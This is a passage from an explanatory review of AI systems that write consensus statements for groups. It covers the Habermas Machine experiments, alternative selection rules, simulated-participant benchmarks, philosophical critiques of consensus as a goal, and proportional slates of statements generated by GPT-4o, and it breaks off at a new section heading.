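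A fair test would give a person the same opinions and task as the model, with enough time to draft. The 2022 comparison shows that a text written for a group usually gets more agreement from the group than one member's opinion does, which isn't surprising. If anything, the single opinion did surprisingly well. The two kinds of text are also sometimes similar. One "consensus" statement in the paper's appendix copies a participant's opinion almost word for word.

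### Why the choice of rule made little difference

Bakker and colleagues also selected statements using different welfare functions, and found no significant difference in the results. How a system weighs people's approval may still matter, but the choice of function changes the result only when one candidate pleases most members but repels someone, and another is tolerable to all. Sixteen drafts by the same model from the same opinions may rarely include both. If the drafts are as alike as repeated replies from one model tend to be, every function will select much the same text.

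Errors in the predictions would also obscure the difference. Suppose four people would all give a statement the same rating, and the reward model's prediction for each person has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The errors partly cancel in the mean, which has a standard deviation of 0.5. The minimum depends only on the lowest prediction, so its standard deviation is higher, at about 0.7. A rule that protects the least satisfied member can't do much good if the model often misidentifies that member.

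Another approach applies the rule while the model is writing the statement. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, do this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They prompt the model separately with each member's opinion and use the probability it then gives a token to measure how well that token suits the member. Their beam search scores each partial statement by how well it suits the member it suits least, keeps the four with the highest scores, extends them, and repeats until it has a complete statement.

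They also try a search that looks four tokens ahead before choosing each one. They argue that a method that considers only the next token may favor noncommittal words, because those offend nobody. By looking further ahead, the search can choose a contentious opening if a qualification later in the sentence makes it acceptable.

Blair and Larson compare methods by calculating a statement's perplexity for each group member and reporting the highest value, so a lower score is better for the least satisfied member. Across three questions from the Habermas Machine's data, the average scores were 2.87 for beam search, 4.18 for lookahead search, 6.35 for picking the best of four finished drafts, and 15.69 for the Habermas Machine's own statements.

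These differences are large, but they may not have much to do with fairness. Beam search optimises almost exactly the quantity that the comparison measures. The Habermas Machine's statements came from Chinchilla, and another model's wording would probably be less predictable to Llama regardless of content, a possibility that Blair and Larson raise. No people rated the statements in this comparison. In a separate check, the researchers compared the model's probabilities with 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion. Giving the model more of a person's opinion improved the match, but even with the whole opinion the correlation was "still somewhat low". The study offers a way to use the welfare function while writing a statement, but it is unknown whether the least satisfied person would notice a difference.

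### Leaving people out without telling them

A statement could win approval because it responds to the people in the group or because it is bland enough for almost anyone to accept. Bakker and colleagues tested this by silently leaving some members' opinions out when the system wrote a statement, then asking both the excluded and included members to rate it. The excluded members agreed with the statement 0.47 points less on the seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 0.7, as given in Bakker's talk), but rated its quality about the same.

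The excluded people agreed less with the statements but did not rate their quality lower, which suggests that the system tailors its statements to the opinions it receives. If these people had been harsher raters, or if the statements had been badly written, the quality ratings would probably have fallen too.

The effect is less than half a step on the scale, though, and an average doesn't show which members are affected most. Take a group of four in which three people want more car-free streets and one wants no change. If the system ignores one of the three, the other two still make the same case, and the statement may hardly differ. If it ignores the opponent, its input contains no reason to mention the shops. Suppose each member is left out equally often, and being left out lowers the opponent's rating by 1.9 points but doesn't change the others' ratings. The average loss is then about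 0.47 points. It would be the same if every member lost 0.47 points, but in the first case the whole loss falls on the minority.

The test also does not show what the included people were responding to. The statement may have addressed their concerns, or it may have repeated a phrase they recognised as their own. A statement that nearly copied one person's opinion would please that person in either case.

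If an organiser left out the opinions of everyone who opposes a plan, checking quality ratings would not expose the omission, because opponents would find the resulting statement just as well written as supporters would. To detect it, the organiser, or someone checking the organiser's work, would have to ask people whether they agree with the statement, including those whose opinions were never given to the model.

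### Training without people

Opinions and ratings from so many people are expensive, and *Self-Agreement* (Ding and Ito, 2023) uses none. Ding and Ito took 1,000 question titles from Yahoo! Answers and had GPT-3 generate three compatible and three conflicting opinions on each. GPT-3 then wrote four candidate agreements for each set of three opinions. A model based on BERT, an older language model that converts sentences into embeddings, measured how similar each candidate was to each opinion. The candidate with the highest total similarity became a training example for the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA.

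Ding and Ito tested the trained model on 100 other questions, again using opinions written by GPT-3 and the same similarity score. Training on the best candidates rather than on randomly chosen ones raised the score from 0.85 to 0.86 for compatible opinions and from 0.79 to 0.81 for conflicting ones. The small model did about as well as GPT-3, which has 25 times as many parameters, so using it would save considerable computation if the score is meaningful.

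Similarity is a poor measure of agreement. "The city should close more streets to cars" and "The city should not close more streets to cars" differ by one word and may score as similar, but hardly anyone would endorse both. Adding up the similarities is also the utilitarian rule, with α at zero, so a candidate can win by closely resembling two opinions and hardly resembling the third. And because the same score selects the training examples and grades the finished model, the test can't show whether the score is wrong.

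Some of the paper's examples contain little disagreement to resolve. In one, all three opinions agree that trans fats are unhealthy and recommend similar ways to eat less of them, so merging the opinions requires some editing but no compromise.

In another example, the question is which country has the top development indicators, and the opinions GPT-3 invented name India, China and the United States. GPT-3 then generated an agreement that all three do. The fine-tuned model's version makes the same claim but adds that "we disagree on which country has the top development indicators". Ding and Ito prefer this version because it acknowledges the disagreement. It is a better report of the three opinions, but it is closer to an opinion summary than to a consensus statement. The confusion comes from their definition of an agreement as a summary that all the users may agree with. The question is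 also largely factual, and neither model checks whether any of the opinions is true.

The method therefore has no human participants who can reject a statement. In the DeepMind study, participants could write something the researchers hadn't foreseen and could reject a statement that a model had scored highly. An exclusion test makes no sense without such participants. Invented opinions are also likely to be less varied than real ones, because simulated survey answers tend to be narrow.

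More recent work uses real positions but simulates the approval. *PoliCon* draws on 2,225 records of European Parliament deliberations from 2009 to 2022. Models must draft resolutions that achieve a given political goal, in tasks that vary the issue, the participating parties and their shares of the seats. A simulation of the parties' votes then determines whether a draft succeeds. According to the abstract of *EuroCon*, an earlier version, even the best models fell short on the more complex tasks. Real records are a better basis for the test than invented opinions, but the result still depends on how well the simulation predicts votes on a text that no parliament has seen.

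Simulated members may agree too readily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) recreated 100 human groups that had discussed the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each simulated member started with a real participant's answer from before the discussion. Measured by submitted answers, groups of ordinary chat models reached full consensus 34 percentage points more often than the human groups, and groups of reasoning models 44 points more often.

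About a fifth of the people never posted anything, while the models almost always did, but this doesn't seem to explain the gaps. They were practically the same when Shao compared groups with matched participation, although only 45 groups remained. The simulated consensus also wasn't related to whether the groups were right. The gap could be larger or smaller for political questions, such as a dispute about car-free streets, because they don't have a correct answer as a logic puzzle does. Still, a developer who tests consensus statements on simulated residents has good reason to expect more agreement from them than from the real residents.

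## Do people prefer AI-written consensus statements, and is consensus the right aim?

In experiments with small groups, people modestly preferred consensus statements written by an AI system, the Habermas Machine, to those a human mediator wrote for the same group. Google DeepMind built the machine after its 2022 system and named it for the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, a leading theorist of democratic deliberation. People approved of its statements fairly reliably, but it is much less clear that the purpose of deliberation is to get people to approve a text. Some critics think the machine removes the most important part of deliberation.

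### From private opinions to a final vote

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), tested the machine on questions such as whether the UK should lower the voting age to 16. The members of a group, usually five people, never talk to one another. Each has five minutes to write an opinion in private, typically about 65 words long. The machine turns the opinions into several draft statements, which the members rate and rank. Each member then writes a critique of the winning draft. The machine writes revised statements based on the opinions, the winning draft and the critiques, and the members rate and rank these too. Finally, each member chooses between the best first draft and the best revision. The process takes about 15 minutes per question. The participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements.

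Each draft that members see has already won a simulated election. A fine-tuned version of Chinchilla, the model behind the 2022 system, generates 16 candidate drafts. A much smaller reward model takes one member's opinion (and critique, if there is one) and predicts how that member would rank all 16. The machine does this for every member, combines the predicted rankings and outputs the winner. It repeats this procedure for each draft on the members' real ballot. Both the simulated and real elections use the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates two at a time.

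Suppose nine residents rank three statements about car-free streets. Under X, streets would become car-free in stages, with exemptions. Under Y, there would be a one-year trial on one street. Under Z, streets would be car-free only at weekends.

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y by 7 to 2, Y beats Z by 6 to 3, and Z beats X by 5 to 4. If one statement had beaten both others, it would simply win, but here each statement loses to one of the others. The Schulze method therefore also counts indirect victories. X beats Y and Y beats Z, which gives a chain from X to Z, and the strength of a chain is the number of votes behind its weakest victory:

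- from X to Z (through Y): min(7, 6) = 6
- from Z to X (directly): 5
- from X to Y (directly): 7
- from Y to X (through Z): min(6, 5) = 5

X has the stronger chain against both rivals, so it wins despite its narrow direct loss to Z. With three statements in a cycle, the rule amounts to ignoring the narrowest victory. (The example has nine residents because a cycle of three among five people always leaves a tie, which needs a further rule to break it.)

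The researchers chose this method because near-duplicates can't split the vote. If five of nine residents want X and four want Z, but the model has written X in two almost identical wordings, a count of first choices might give those wordings 3 and 2 votes. Z would then win with 4, although most residents prefer either wording of X to Z. In two-way comparisons, each wording of X beats Z by 5 to 4. This helps when one model writes all the candidate statements from the same opinions, since many of the statements will probably be alike.

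### Why rankings replaced ratings

The 2022 system averaged or otherwise combined predicted ratings, which assumes that one person's 6 means the same as another's. Combining rankings doesn't require this assumption. Someone who would rate two statements 1 and 7 has as much influence as someone who would rate them 3 and 5, and raising all of one person's predicted scores by the same amount doesn't change their ranking.

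However, rankings ignore how strongly people feel. Suppose three members of a five-person group would rate statement A 5 and statement B 4, while the other two would rate A 1 and B 4. B has the higher mean (4.0 against 3.4) and nobody dislikes it, but A wins by three votes to two. A group that wants to protect strongly opposed members would need a different rule. In their 2026 paper on AI mediation, Tessler and colleagues note that a developer could change the rule to give minorities more influence, and they see the explicit choice of rule as an advantage. They also concede that the machine relies on people stating their real opinions. A member who exaggerates can still influence the predicted rankings, although the effect is hard to foresee.

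### What the experiments found

Of the 5,734 participants, 2,473 supplied training data, so no more than about 3,300 tested the finished machine. All were adults in the UK.

| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human mediators | 439 in 75 groups | The machine's statement against a human mediator's | Members preferred the machine's 56% of the time |
| Three main cohorts | 1,692 in 349 groups | Revised against first statements; positions before and after | Members preferred the revision 64% to 68% of the time; agreement rose by 6 to 9 points |
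| Critiques withheld | 245 in 50 groups | Statements written with and without the critiques | Members ranked statements written with the critiques higher |
| Opinions only | 372 in 75 groups | Positions before and after rating one another's opinions | No detectable change in agreement |
| Virtual citizens' assembly | 200, representative of the UK population | Positions before and after | Agreement rose, as in the main cohorts |

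To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers randomly picked one person in each group of six to mediate. These mediators received training and a generous bonus for each of their statements that the group liked best, but they weren't professionals. A lead of 56% to 44% over motivated beginners is modest, and it doesn't show how the machine would compare with an experienced mediator. In this experiment, neither the machine nor the humans could revise a statement in response to critiques. The machine's clearest advantage was speed, as it took seconds and people took minutes.

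Its statements were also longer, at 126 words on average against 105, and length affected the ratings. Members still agreed more with the machine's statements when the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found them clearer, more informative, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. However, the panel's ratings didn't differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. So members preferred the machine's statements, but this experiment doesn't show that those statements represented people's opinions more faithfully.

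The critiques helped the machine write statements that members preferred. Members might have preferred the revised statements only because they came later and had taken more effort, so the researchers had another 50 groups write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. The groups preferred that version's statements.

Tessler and colleagues tested versions of the machine without some of its parts and found that the simulated election mattered most. Their small reward model also outperformed a large general-purpose model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, given only a prompt, which they attribute to the small model's training on people's rankings. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, so a current model might do better.

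If the simulated election matters most, a person's influence depends on how well the machine predicts their reactions. The 2026 paper warns that these predictions may be less accurate for people who don't write in standard English or who struggle to express their views. They would lose influence without anyone noticing, even though the voting rule treats every predicted ranking equally. The paper suggests showing members their predicted rankings so that they can correct them.

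### Did the groups become less divided?

Tessler and colleagues measured division by asking group members, before and after the discussions, whether they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". Group agreement is the gap between the share who agree and the share who disagree, so a group that splits 4–1 scores 60 points and a unanimous group scores 100.

In the three main cohorts, agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points. When one member of a group of five switches to the majority side, the agreement score rises by 40 points, so a gain of 8 points corresponds to one such switch in every five discussions. In the first cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. But participants said that their view hadn't changed in 60% of discussions and that it had moved closer to the group's in 30%.

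Reading other people's opinions doesn't by itself explain the shift. In the opinions-only experiment, participants read and rated what the others in their group had written but saw no group statement, and their agreement changed by −0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. These participants didn't talk to one another either, so the experiment can't show whether the machine works better than an ordinary conversation.

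The effect does not seem to require an AI either. In the experiment with human mediators, the researchers found similar convergence in rounds where the mediator's statement beat the machine's. They suggest that the convergence may come from caucus mediation, in which a mediator deals with each person privately and then proposes a text. The analysis was exploratory, but it fits the finding that members who endorsed the final statement more strongly also moved more towards the others' initial positions.

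For the virtual citizens' assembly, the Sortition Foundation, which runs such assemblies, recruited people to match the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. Participants met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023, and every group discussed the same nine questions. On five of them, opinion moved in a consistent direction. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and for making asylum easier to get from 39% to 51%. The evidence of a shift was weaker on national pride, the minimum wage and net zero. Opinion on Brexit didn't move.

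These shifts are hard to interpret because no comparison group discussed the nine questions without the machine. A biased model could push many groups the same way, so the researchers checked whether groups moved further towards "agree" when more of their statements leaned that way. The relationship was positive but not statistically significant, so a large effect is unlikely but a small one remains possible. The assembly also skipped the stage where participants normally hear from experts. The machine doesn't check facts, so ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement.

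### How much weight did minority opinions get?

A system designed to win approval might simply write what the majority wants. To test this, Tessler and colleagues computed embeddings for each opinion and statement, and for two blunt answers, a yes and a no to a position such as raising taxes. They scored each text by its position on the line between the two answers.

They then worked out how much weight the minority's opinions would need for a weighted average of the members' scores to match the statement's score. Suppose "no" is at 0 and "yes" is at 1, the majority's opinions average 0.8, and the minority's average 0.2. If the minority has weight w, the statement should be at

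0.2w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 − 0.6w.

A statement at 0.626 gives the minority a weight of 0.29, and one at 0.584 gives it a weight of 0.36. The study estimated these same weights by regression across many groups. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their weight rose from 0.29 in the first statements to 0.36 in the revised ones.

Tessler and colleagues' explanation is that the first statement suits the majority, so the minority objects to it, and the machine then revises it in response. This is plausible, since satisfied members have little to criticise. The groups preferred the revised statements, which suggests that the majority didn't mind the change much.

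The measure is rough, because the position scores account for only about 41% of the variation in how strongly people said they agreed or disagreed. More importantly, a single scale from "yes" to "no" can't show whether a statement includes the minority's reasons. If a resident opposes car-free streets because shops would lose customers, the machine can add "the city should proceed carefully", which moves the statement towards "no" and raises its minority weight without mentioning shops.

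Meanwhile, people tended to move towards the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of the discussions that began with a disagreement, and the minority in 20% to 26%. Random changes of mind would have favoured the minority, because the majority has more members to lose. Groups whose statements leaned more often towards the majority didn't shift further towards it, so the shift doesn't seem to come from repeated exposure to the majority's view. Still, the minority lost supporters while gaining influence over the text, and a favourable minority weight doesn't reflect that loss.

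### Agreement as a result and as an attitude

Tessler and colleagues justify the machine's name by citing Habermas's proposal that rational people will agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions. Habermas rejected the connection. The blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025) cites an April 2025 report in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, in which he argued that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and said they were apparently using his name for promotion.

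Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) that they were wrong to treat agreement as the necessary end of deliberation. Habermas distinguished communicative action, in which people give reasons and are open to persuasion, from strategic action, in which they only try to get their way. On Palomo Hernández's reading, people who deliberate must be willing to reach an agreement, but they don't have to reach one. Habermas even called consensus "unattainable", and he held that any result must remain open to challenge. But the machine's process has to end with an agreed text. If a group concludes that its positions are irreconcilable, Palomo Hernández argues, the machine has failed, even though the deliberation may have been good.

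Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025), is more sympathetic. He accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces, how morally inclusive it is, and what sort of rationality it embodies. Zaghouani, in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), reads Volpe as arguing that optimising for consensus may fundamentally conflict with deliberation, understood as people communicating autonomously.

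The developers' 2026 paper doesn't mention either critic. The developers, Tessler and colleagues, presented a version of it at a workshop in April 2025, before the critics' papers came out. They do address the issue, though, by describing the goal as common ground, meaning propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them deeply. A group could therefore endorse a statement such as "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". Tessler and colleagues also call the machine's output a proposal for people to criticise, approve or reject.

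This answers part of the objection. A text that accurately states what divides a group can win everyone's approval without anyone giving up their position, and treating the text as a proposal leaves it open to challenge. But the machine produces such a text only if it predicts that members will rank it above the alternatives, and a vague text that hides the conflict may rank higher. The experiments also always ended with a winner. Members could give every statement a low rating, but in the last step they could only choose which of two they preferred. Adding "none of these describes our common ground" to the ballot would be a simple improvement, and it would show how often a group wanted a joint statement.

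Palomo Hernández also argues that the Habermas Machine relies on a utilitarian idea of fairness, because it picks the statement with the highest average approval. The main version of the 2022 system did this, but the Habermas Machine counts rankings instead. His broader complaint is that the machine takes people's preferences as given, when deliberation ought to help form them. Some participants did change their positions in the experiments, which partly contradicts this. He replies, in effect, that they were responding to an algorithm's prediction of what they would accept rather than to one another's arguments. Both views are partly right, since the group statements could contain other people's reasons, but no participant ever had to answer another's objection.

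### Political choices in the design

Other objections concern decisions the developers made for the participants. They used Chinchilla to generate 10,000 questions from 175 of their own examples, then removed questions that were likely to provoke offensive comments or were otherwise unsuitable. Palomo Hernández argues that a political community should choose its own topics, and that a model that learns from past controversies will overlook matters that everyone takes for granted but perhaps shouldn't. One of the examples asks whether to "further increase" corporate taxes, which implies they have already gone up.

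As he acknowledges, the machine could work just as well with questions that participants choose, so this is a weakness of the experiments rather than of the system. Leaving out inflammatory questions is also defensible in a study with paid volunteers. But in a real assembly, whoever sets the questions has considerable power, and a fair voting rule at the end doesn't correct for a biased choice of questions.

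The machine treats participants as separate individuals, which would be harder to change. Palomo Hernández points out that parties, unions and other associations have no role in the process, although they connect a small assembly to the wider public. He also suggests that a socially useful AI tool serves Google's interest in a favourable image and light regulation. That motive is a reason to want independent tests, but it doesn't make the results wrong. Zaghouani cites a related argument by Oleart and Palomo Hernández that treating democratic problems as technical ones takes the politics out of them and sidelines the organisations that represent people.

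Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* extends this criticism, arguing that when values really conflict, democracy can only manage the conflict openly. Mechanisms such as opposition rights and judicial review let the losing side try again later. The essay also argues that an AI system has to optimise for something, and that one optimising for consensus favours some values over others, whatever its designers intended.

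That is correct, but it also applies to the alternatives. A majority vote favours the larger side, and an open debate favours confident speakers. The important question is whether people can see and change the choice. Anyone can see and replace the Habermas Machine's voting rule, but its learned predictions are much harder to inspect. The 2026 paper acknowledges that such opacity can undermine a system's legitimacy.

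### Is a good text enough?

Even if everyone sincerely endorses a consensus statement, they might miss what they would have learned from a conversation. An article in Communications of the ACM argues that disagreements and emotional responses help people understand the values behind one another's positions. It says that mutual respect requires people to engage directly, and that support for an AI-generated statement can't replace this. The article also criticises the Habermas Machine study for measuring agreement and endorsement but not social relationships.

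A shopkeeper and the parent of a child with asthma might endorse the same statement about car-free streets whether they argued in person or only wrote to a machine. Arguing in person would make each answer the other's strongest point, and they may then find the next dispute easier. They may learn little about each other by writing to a machine.

Tessler and colleagues largely concede the point. They write that private mediation lacks the trust, empathy and reciprocity of face-to-face discussion, and that people may struggle to carry out a policy together without trust. But people may also be more honest in private, when nobody is judging them. After the experiments, participants mostly felt they had influenced the outcome, almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view, and often said they had learned about other viewpoints. This suggests the process wasn't alienating, but it doesn't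 show that participants came to trust or respect one another.

The 2026 paper also cites a study by Gelauff and colleagues (2023) of Stanford's online deliberation platform, where participants rated discussions with an AI moderator about as highly as those with a human one. The result supports using AI moderators, but not replacing the conversation, because people on that platform still talk to one another while the software manages the discussion. A useful test would randomly assign groups to the Habermas Machine or to a moderated conversation, then check months later whether members could state their opponents' reasons and still accepted the outcome.

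Approval may also depend on what people believe about the machine. In a letter to *Science* in May 2025, summarised in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest that participants may trust the system because they misunderstand design choices such as the ranking method. People who think a computer is reporting what they have in common might be less impressed if they knew it had picked the text it predicted they would like. Tessler and colleagues recommend explaining clearly how the machine works, though mainly to overcome distrust, whereas Cohen and Kugelberg worry that people may trust it too much. An experiment could address both concerns by explaining the machine to only some groups and comparing their ratings with those of the other groups.

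### From a statement to a decision

A more basic objection is that disagreement among citizens may not be democracy's main problem. Brendan Nyhan and Rocío Titiunik argue this in *Public opinion alone won't save democracy* (2024), a commentary in the same issue of *Science* as the Habermas Machine study. Ball quotes them in *The New World* as saying that preventing the erosion of democracy requires "an equal focus on political institutions, electoral rules, and the behaviour of elites".

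This limits what we can expect from the machine in practice, but it doesn't cast doubt on the experiments. If a citizens' assembly agrees on a statement about asylum policy, the government can still ignore it, and politicians who gain from the conflict have no reason to stop encouraging it. The machine's developers have no real answer to this. They say it is no cure-all, and ask whether people would take part in good faith if the outcome had political consequences, and whether people would keep trusting the machine if it became the subject of a political fight. The uses they suggest include modest ones, such as in school boards and neighbourhood associations, where the people who agree on a text can often act on it themselves.

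Zaghouani proposes a design that takes several of the criticisms into account. Every candidate statement would have to include at least one minority critique and a line naming the conflicts that remain. The system would choose among candidates by

score = α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure,

where diversity measures how well the text represents minority clusters, and erasure is a penalty for leaving out critiques that people have marked as important. Participants' representatives would help set the limits for the four weights. Members could challenge any clause that misrepresents them, and people would have to ratify the result and could veto it. To find out whose opinion influenced a clause, the system would remove that opinion, generate the text again and see what changed.

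With δ above zero, a bland statement that everybody tolerates could score lower than one that describes the dispute, as the critics want. But coverage, diversity and erasure all rely on embedding similarity, which has the same weakness here as in Ding and Ito's method. Zaghouani also presents only a blueprint and reports no trial with participants.

As of October 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated the comparison between the Habermas Machine and human mediators, and no public body is known to have used the machine for a real decision. Other researchers have used the questions and human ratings that DeepMind published, as Blair and Larson did when they compared ways of writing consensus statements. But in 2025, Palomo Hernández noted that the machine was not available to the public and that only its designers had tested it. The closest thing to a practical application in the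 developers' 2026 paper is Supernotes, a similar tool for Community Notes, the system in which users of X add context to misleading posts. Tessler and colleagues call the early evidence that it improves the notes promising.

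## Is one statement enough, or does a large group need several?

A statement that satisfies five people will rarely satisfy a hundred. If each person independently had a 95% chance of accepting a statement, a group of five would accept it unanimously 77% of the time, and a group of 100 only 0.6% of the time. To keep everyone's support, the writer has to make the statement vaguer, until it is something like "The city should balance access and clean air." A more specific statement loses the support of a faction. In the car-free streets example, a plan for expansion with exemptions might win over everyone except the 20% who want no change, and it would leave out their view entirely.

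Some researchers therefore produce a slate, a short list of statements that may contradict one another, each meant for a different part of the group. A slate is closer to an opinion summary than to a consensus statement, so it can't settle what the city should do. The hard part is dividing the list fairly among the parts of the group.

### Choosing from what people wrote

In Polis, the discussion tool whose clustering method OvertonBench adapted, participants write short statements about a question and vote on one another's. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, explain that the votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. From this table, software infers which people have similar views, then picks statements supported by people who otherwise have little in common.

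Suppose 70 residents favour car-free streets and 30 oppose them. If 95% of the supporters and 15% of the opponents agree with "Close the whole centre to cars", that statement has 71% support overall. If 65% of the supporters and 70% of the opponents agree with "Let delivery vans in until 10 a.m.", that one has 66.5%. A simple count ranks the first statement higher, but a search for agreement across the two groups ranks the second higher. Such a search can reveal common ground that people had overlooked, but agreement about delivery vans doesn't settle whether streets should be car-free, so a useful report also has to present the opposing positions.

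Polis can only offer statements that somebody has written. Its chief executive, Colin Megill, also calls reporting a bottleneck because the discussions are laborious to moderate and the results are dense (quoted in Revel and Pénigaud).

Language models might help with both problems. In a 2023 position paper on Polis, Small and colleagues saw uses for them in finding topics, moderating, summarising, identifying consensus, predicting votes and deciding which comments to show to whom. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Fish, Gölz and colleagues point out that Small and colleagues ran experiments on predicting votes, but proposed no specific algorithm for summaries and did not test them systematically. The position paper therefore doesn't show that such summaries are accurate.

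### A model that writes the slate

Fish and colleagues developed a method that uses a language model to predict how highly a given person would rate a given statement, and to write new statements for a given set of people. An ordinary algorithm decides which people and statements to give the model.

Suppose 100 residents need a slate of five statements, each of which should represent 20 people. In the first round, the algorithm looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating from the residents is highest. It adds this statement to the slate, sets aside the 20 people who would rate it highest, and repeats the search with the remaining 80, then 60, 40 and 20.

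Scoring statements this way discourages vagueness. On a scale from 0 to 6, a bland statement that all 100 residents would rate 3 has a 20th-best rating of 3. A blunt demand for more car-free streets that 50 residents would rate 6 and the rest 0 has a 20th-best rating of 6, so it wins. Only the last round resembles the search for a single consensus statement, because the fifth statement has to suit all 20 remaining people, however little they have in common.

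### The proportional guarantee

The method aims for a property that Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. Take n people and a slate of k statements. The slate has the property if one can divide the people among the statements, with n/k people for each (rounded up or down), so that no group S, alternative statement α and rating θ meet all of these conditions:

- S has at least n/k members.
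- Every member of S would rate α at θ or higher.
- Every member of S rates the statement they got below θ.

For 100 people and five statements, n/k is 20, so any 20 people who share a position have a claim to one of the statements. Suppose the residents split 50–30–20 between broad expansion, exemptions and no change, and the slate has three statements for expansion and two for exemptions. The 20 residents who want no change would rate all five at 1 or lower, but they would all give a 6 to "Keep the current access, because shops depend on it." With θ = 6, they meet all three conditions, so the slate fails.

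Replacing one of the expansion statements with theirs solves the problem. The two remaining expansion statements have room for only 40 of the 50 people who want broad expansion, so the other ten get a statement about exemptions. Those ten may be unhappy with it, but they are too few to claim a statement of their own.

The equal division also prevents a small group from getting most of the statements on the slate. Suppose 80 residents want expansion and 20 want no change, and the slate has one statement for expansion and four versions of "no change". An older property, justified representation, allows this slate because all 80 can share the one statement they like. Under the balanced version, only 20 of them can be assigned to it. The other 60 are assigned statements they reject, so they are entitled to better ones. The slate passes only if it has four statements that supporters of expansion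 like.

The definition counts only each person's rating of the statement assigned to them, not their total satisfaction with the slate, which also discourages vague statements. For example, a shopkeeper and a cyclist might each rate a statement in their own terms 3, the other's statement 0, and either of two bland statements 2. If ratings were added across a slate of two statements, the bland pair would beat the specific pair by 4 to 3 for each person. When only the assigned statement counts, the specific pair wins by 3 to 2. Fish and colleagues chose this rule because bland statements reveal little about how opinion is distributed.

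The guarantee is still weaker than it may sound. Nineteen people with a shared position have no claim, and a group of 20 loses its claim at a given rating as soon as one member gets a statement they rate that highly, even if the other 19 don't. If the slate has only one statement, n/k is 100, so only the whole population can make a claim, and even a faction of 80 has none. A proportional guarantee of this kind therefore means little for a single consensus statement.

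### How accurate the model has to be

To see why the algorithm has this property, take any 20 people who would all rate some statement α at θ or higher, and consider the first round in which the algorithm sets one of them aside. At the start of that round, all 20 are still waiting, so α's 20th-best rating is at least θ. The algorithm picks the statement with the highest 20th-best rating, so the 20th-best rating of its choice is also at least θ. The person it sets aside is among the 20 who rate that choice highest, and therefore gets a statement they rate at θ or higher.

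This reasoning assumes that the model predicts every rating exactly and finds the best possible statement in each round. The model also has to consider enough people at once. Fish and colleagues prove that if a model could consider only 16 of the 100 residents when writing a statement, no procedure could guarantee the property, however many times it queried the model.

For very large populations, a random sample is provably enough if people's preferences have some structure. The required sample size is proportional to k⁴(d + ln(k/p)), where k is the number of statements, d measures how complex the preferences are, and p is the accepted chance of failure. If opinions vary along three dimensions, one of which might be religious to secular, d is 4. For five statements and a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the expression comes to about 12,000, and the sample size is that number times an unspecified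 constant. Sampling could be useful in a national consultation but not in a group of 100.

Real models make mistakes, so the researchers measured how well OpenAI's GPT-4o did each task. They had 100 US residents answer questions about abortion in their own words. Each person also rated how well five example statements captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). Given a person's answers and four of their ratings, GPT-4o predicted the fifth with an average error of 0.93 points. When two real ratings differed, its predictions put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. These predictions are accurate enough to be useful, but far from the exact ones the proof requires. Participants also spent a median of 26 minutes on the survey, far longer than most people would spend on a comment to their city council.

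GPT-4o was bad at finding people who might agree with one another, so the researchers used a clustering algorithm for that and had the model write statements for the resulting groups. To test the writing, they drew groups of four participants and compared a generated statement with the four the members had written. They scored each statement by the lowest rating any member was predicted to give it. The generated statement beat all four in 61% of cases, compared with an expected 20% if it were no better than theirs. However, GPT-4o also predicted the ratings, and nobody in the groups saw the generated statements.

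### The abortion test

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues used the 100 residents' answers to generate a slate of five statements, then had 100 different US residents rate them. Three statements were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. The researchers assigned 20 of the new participants to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of the 100 people, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well".

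People gave the statements they were assigned a mean rating of 5.31, compared with 2.74 for all the statements in the survey, which included five from a rival slate. On an issue like abortion, several statements can clearly satisfy people in a way that one could not.

The test gives weaker evidence for the algorithm itself. The rival slate came from a single prompt that gave GPT-4o all the answers and asked for five statements. That slate's mean rating was 5.15, and 78 of the 100 people felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented. The algorithm's lead of six people may be due to chance.

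The test also doesn't prove that the slate was proportional. For each slate, the researchers used the definition above to look for groups who would jointly prefer a statement from the other slate. The largest such group had five people for the researchers' own slate and nine for the rival, and a group of 20 would have been a violation. Both slates passed, but each was tested against only five alternatives, and 20 people might still have jointly preferred a statement that nobody wrote.

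### PROSE and the word budget

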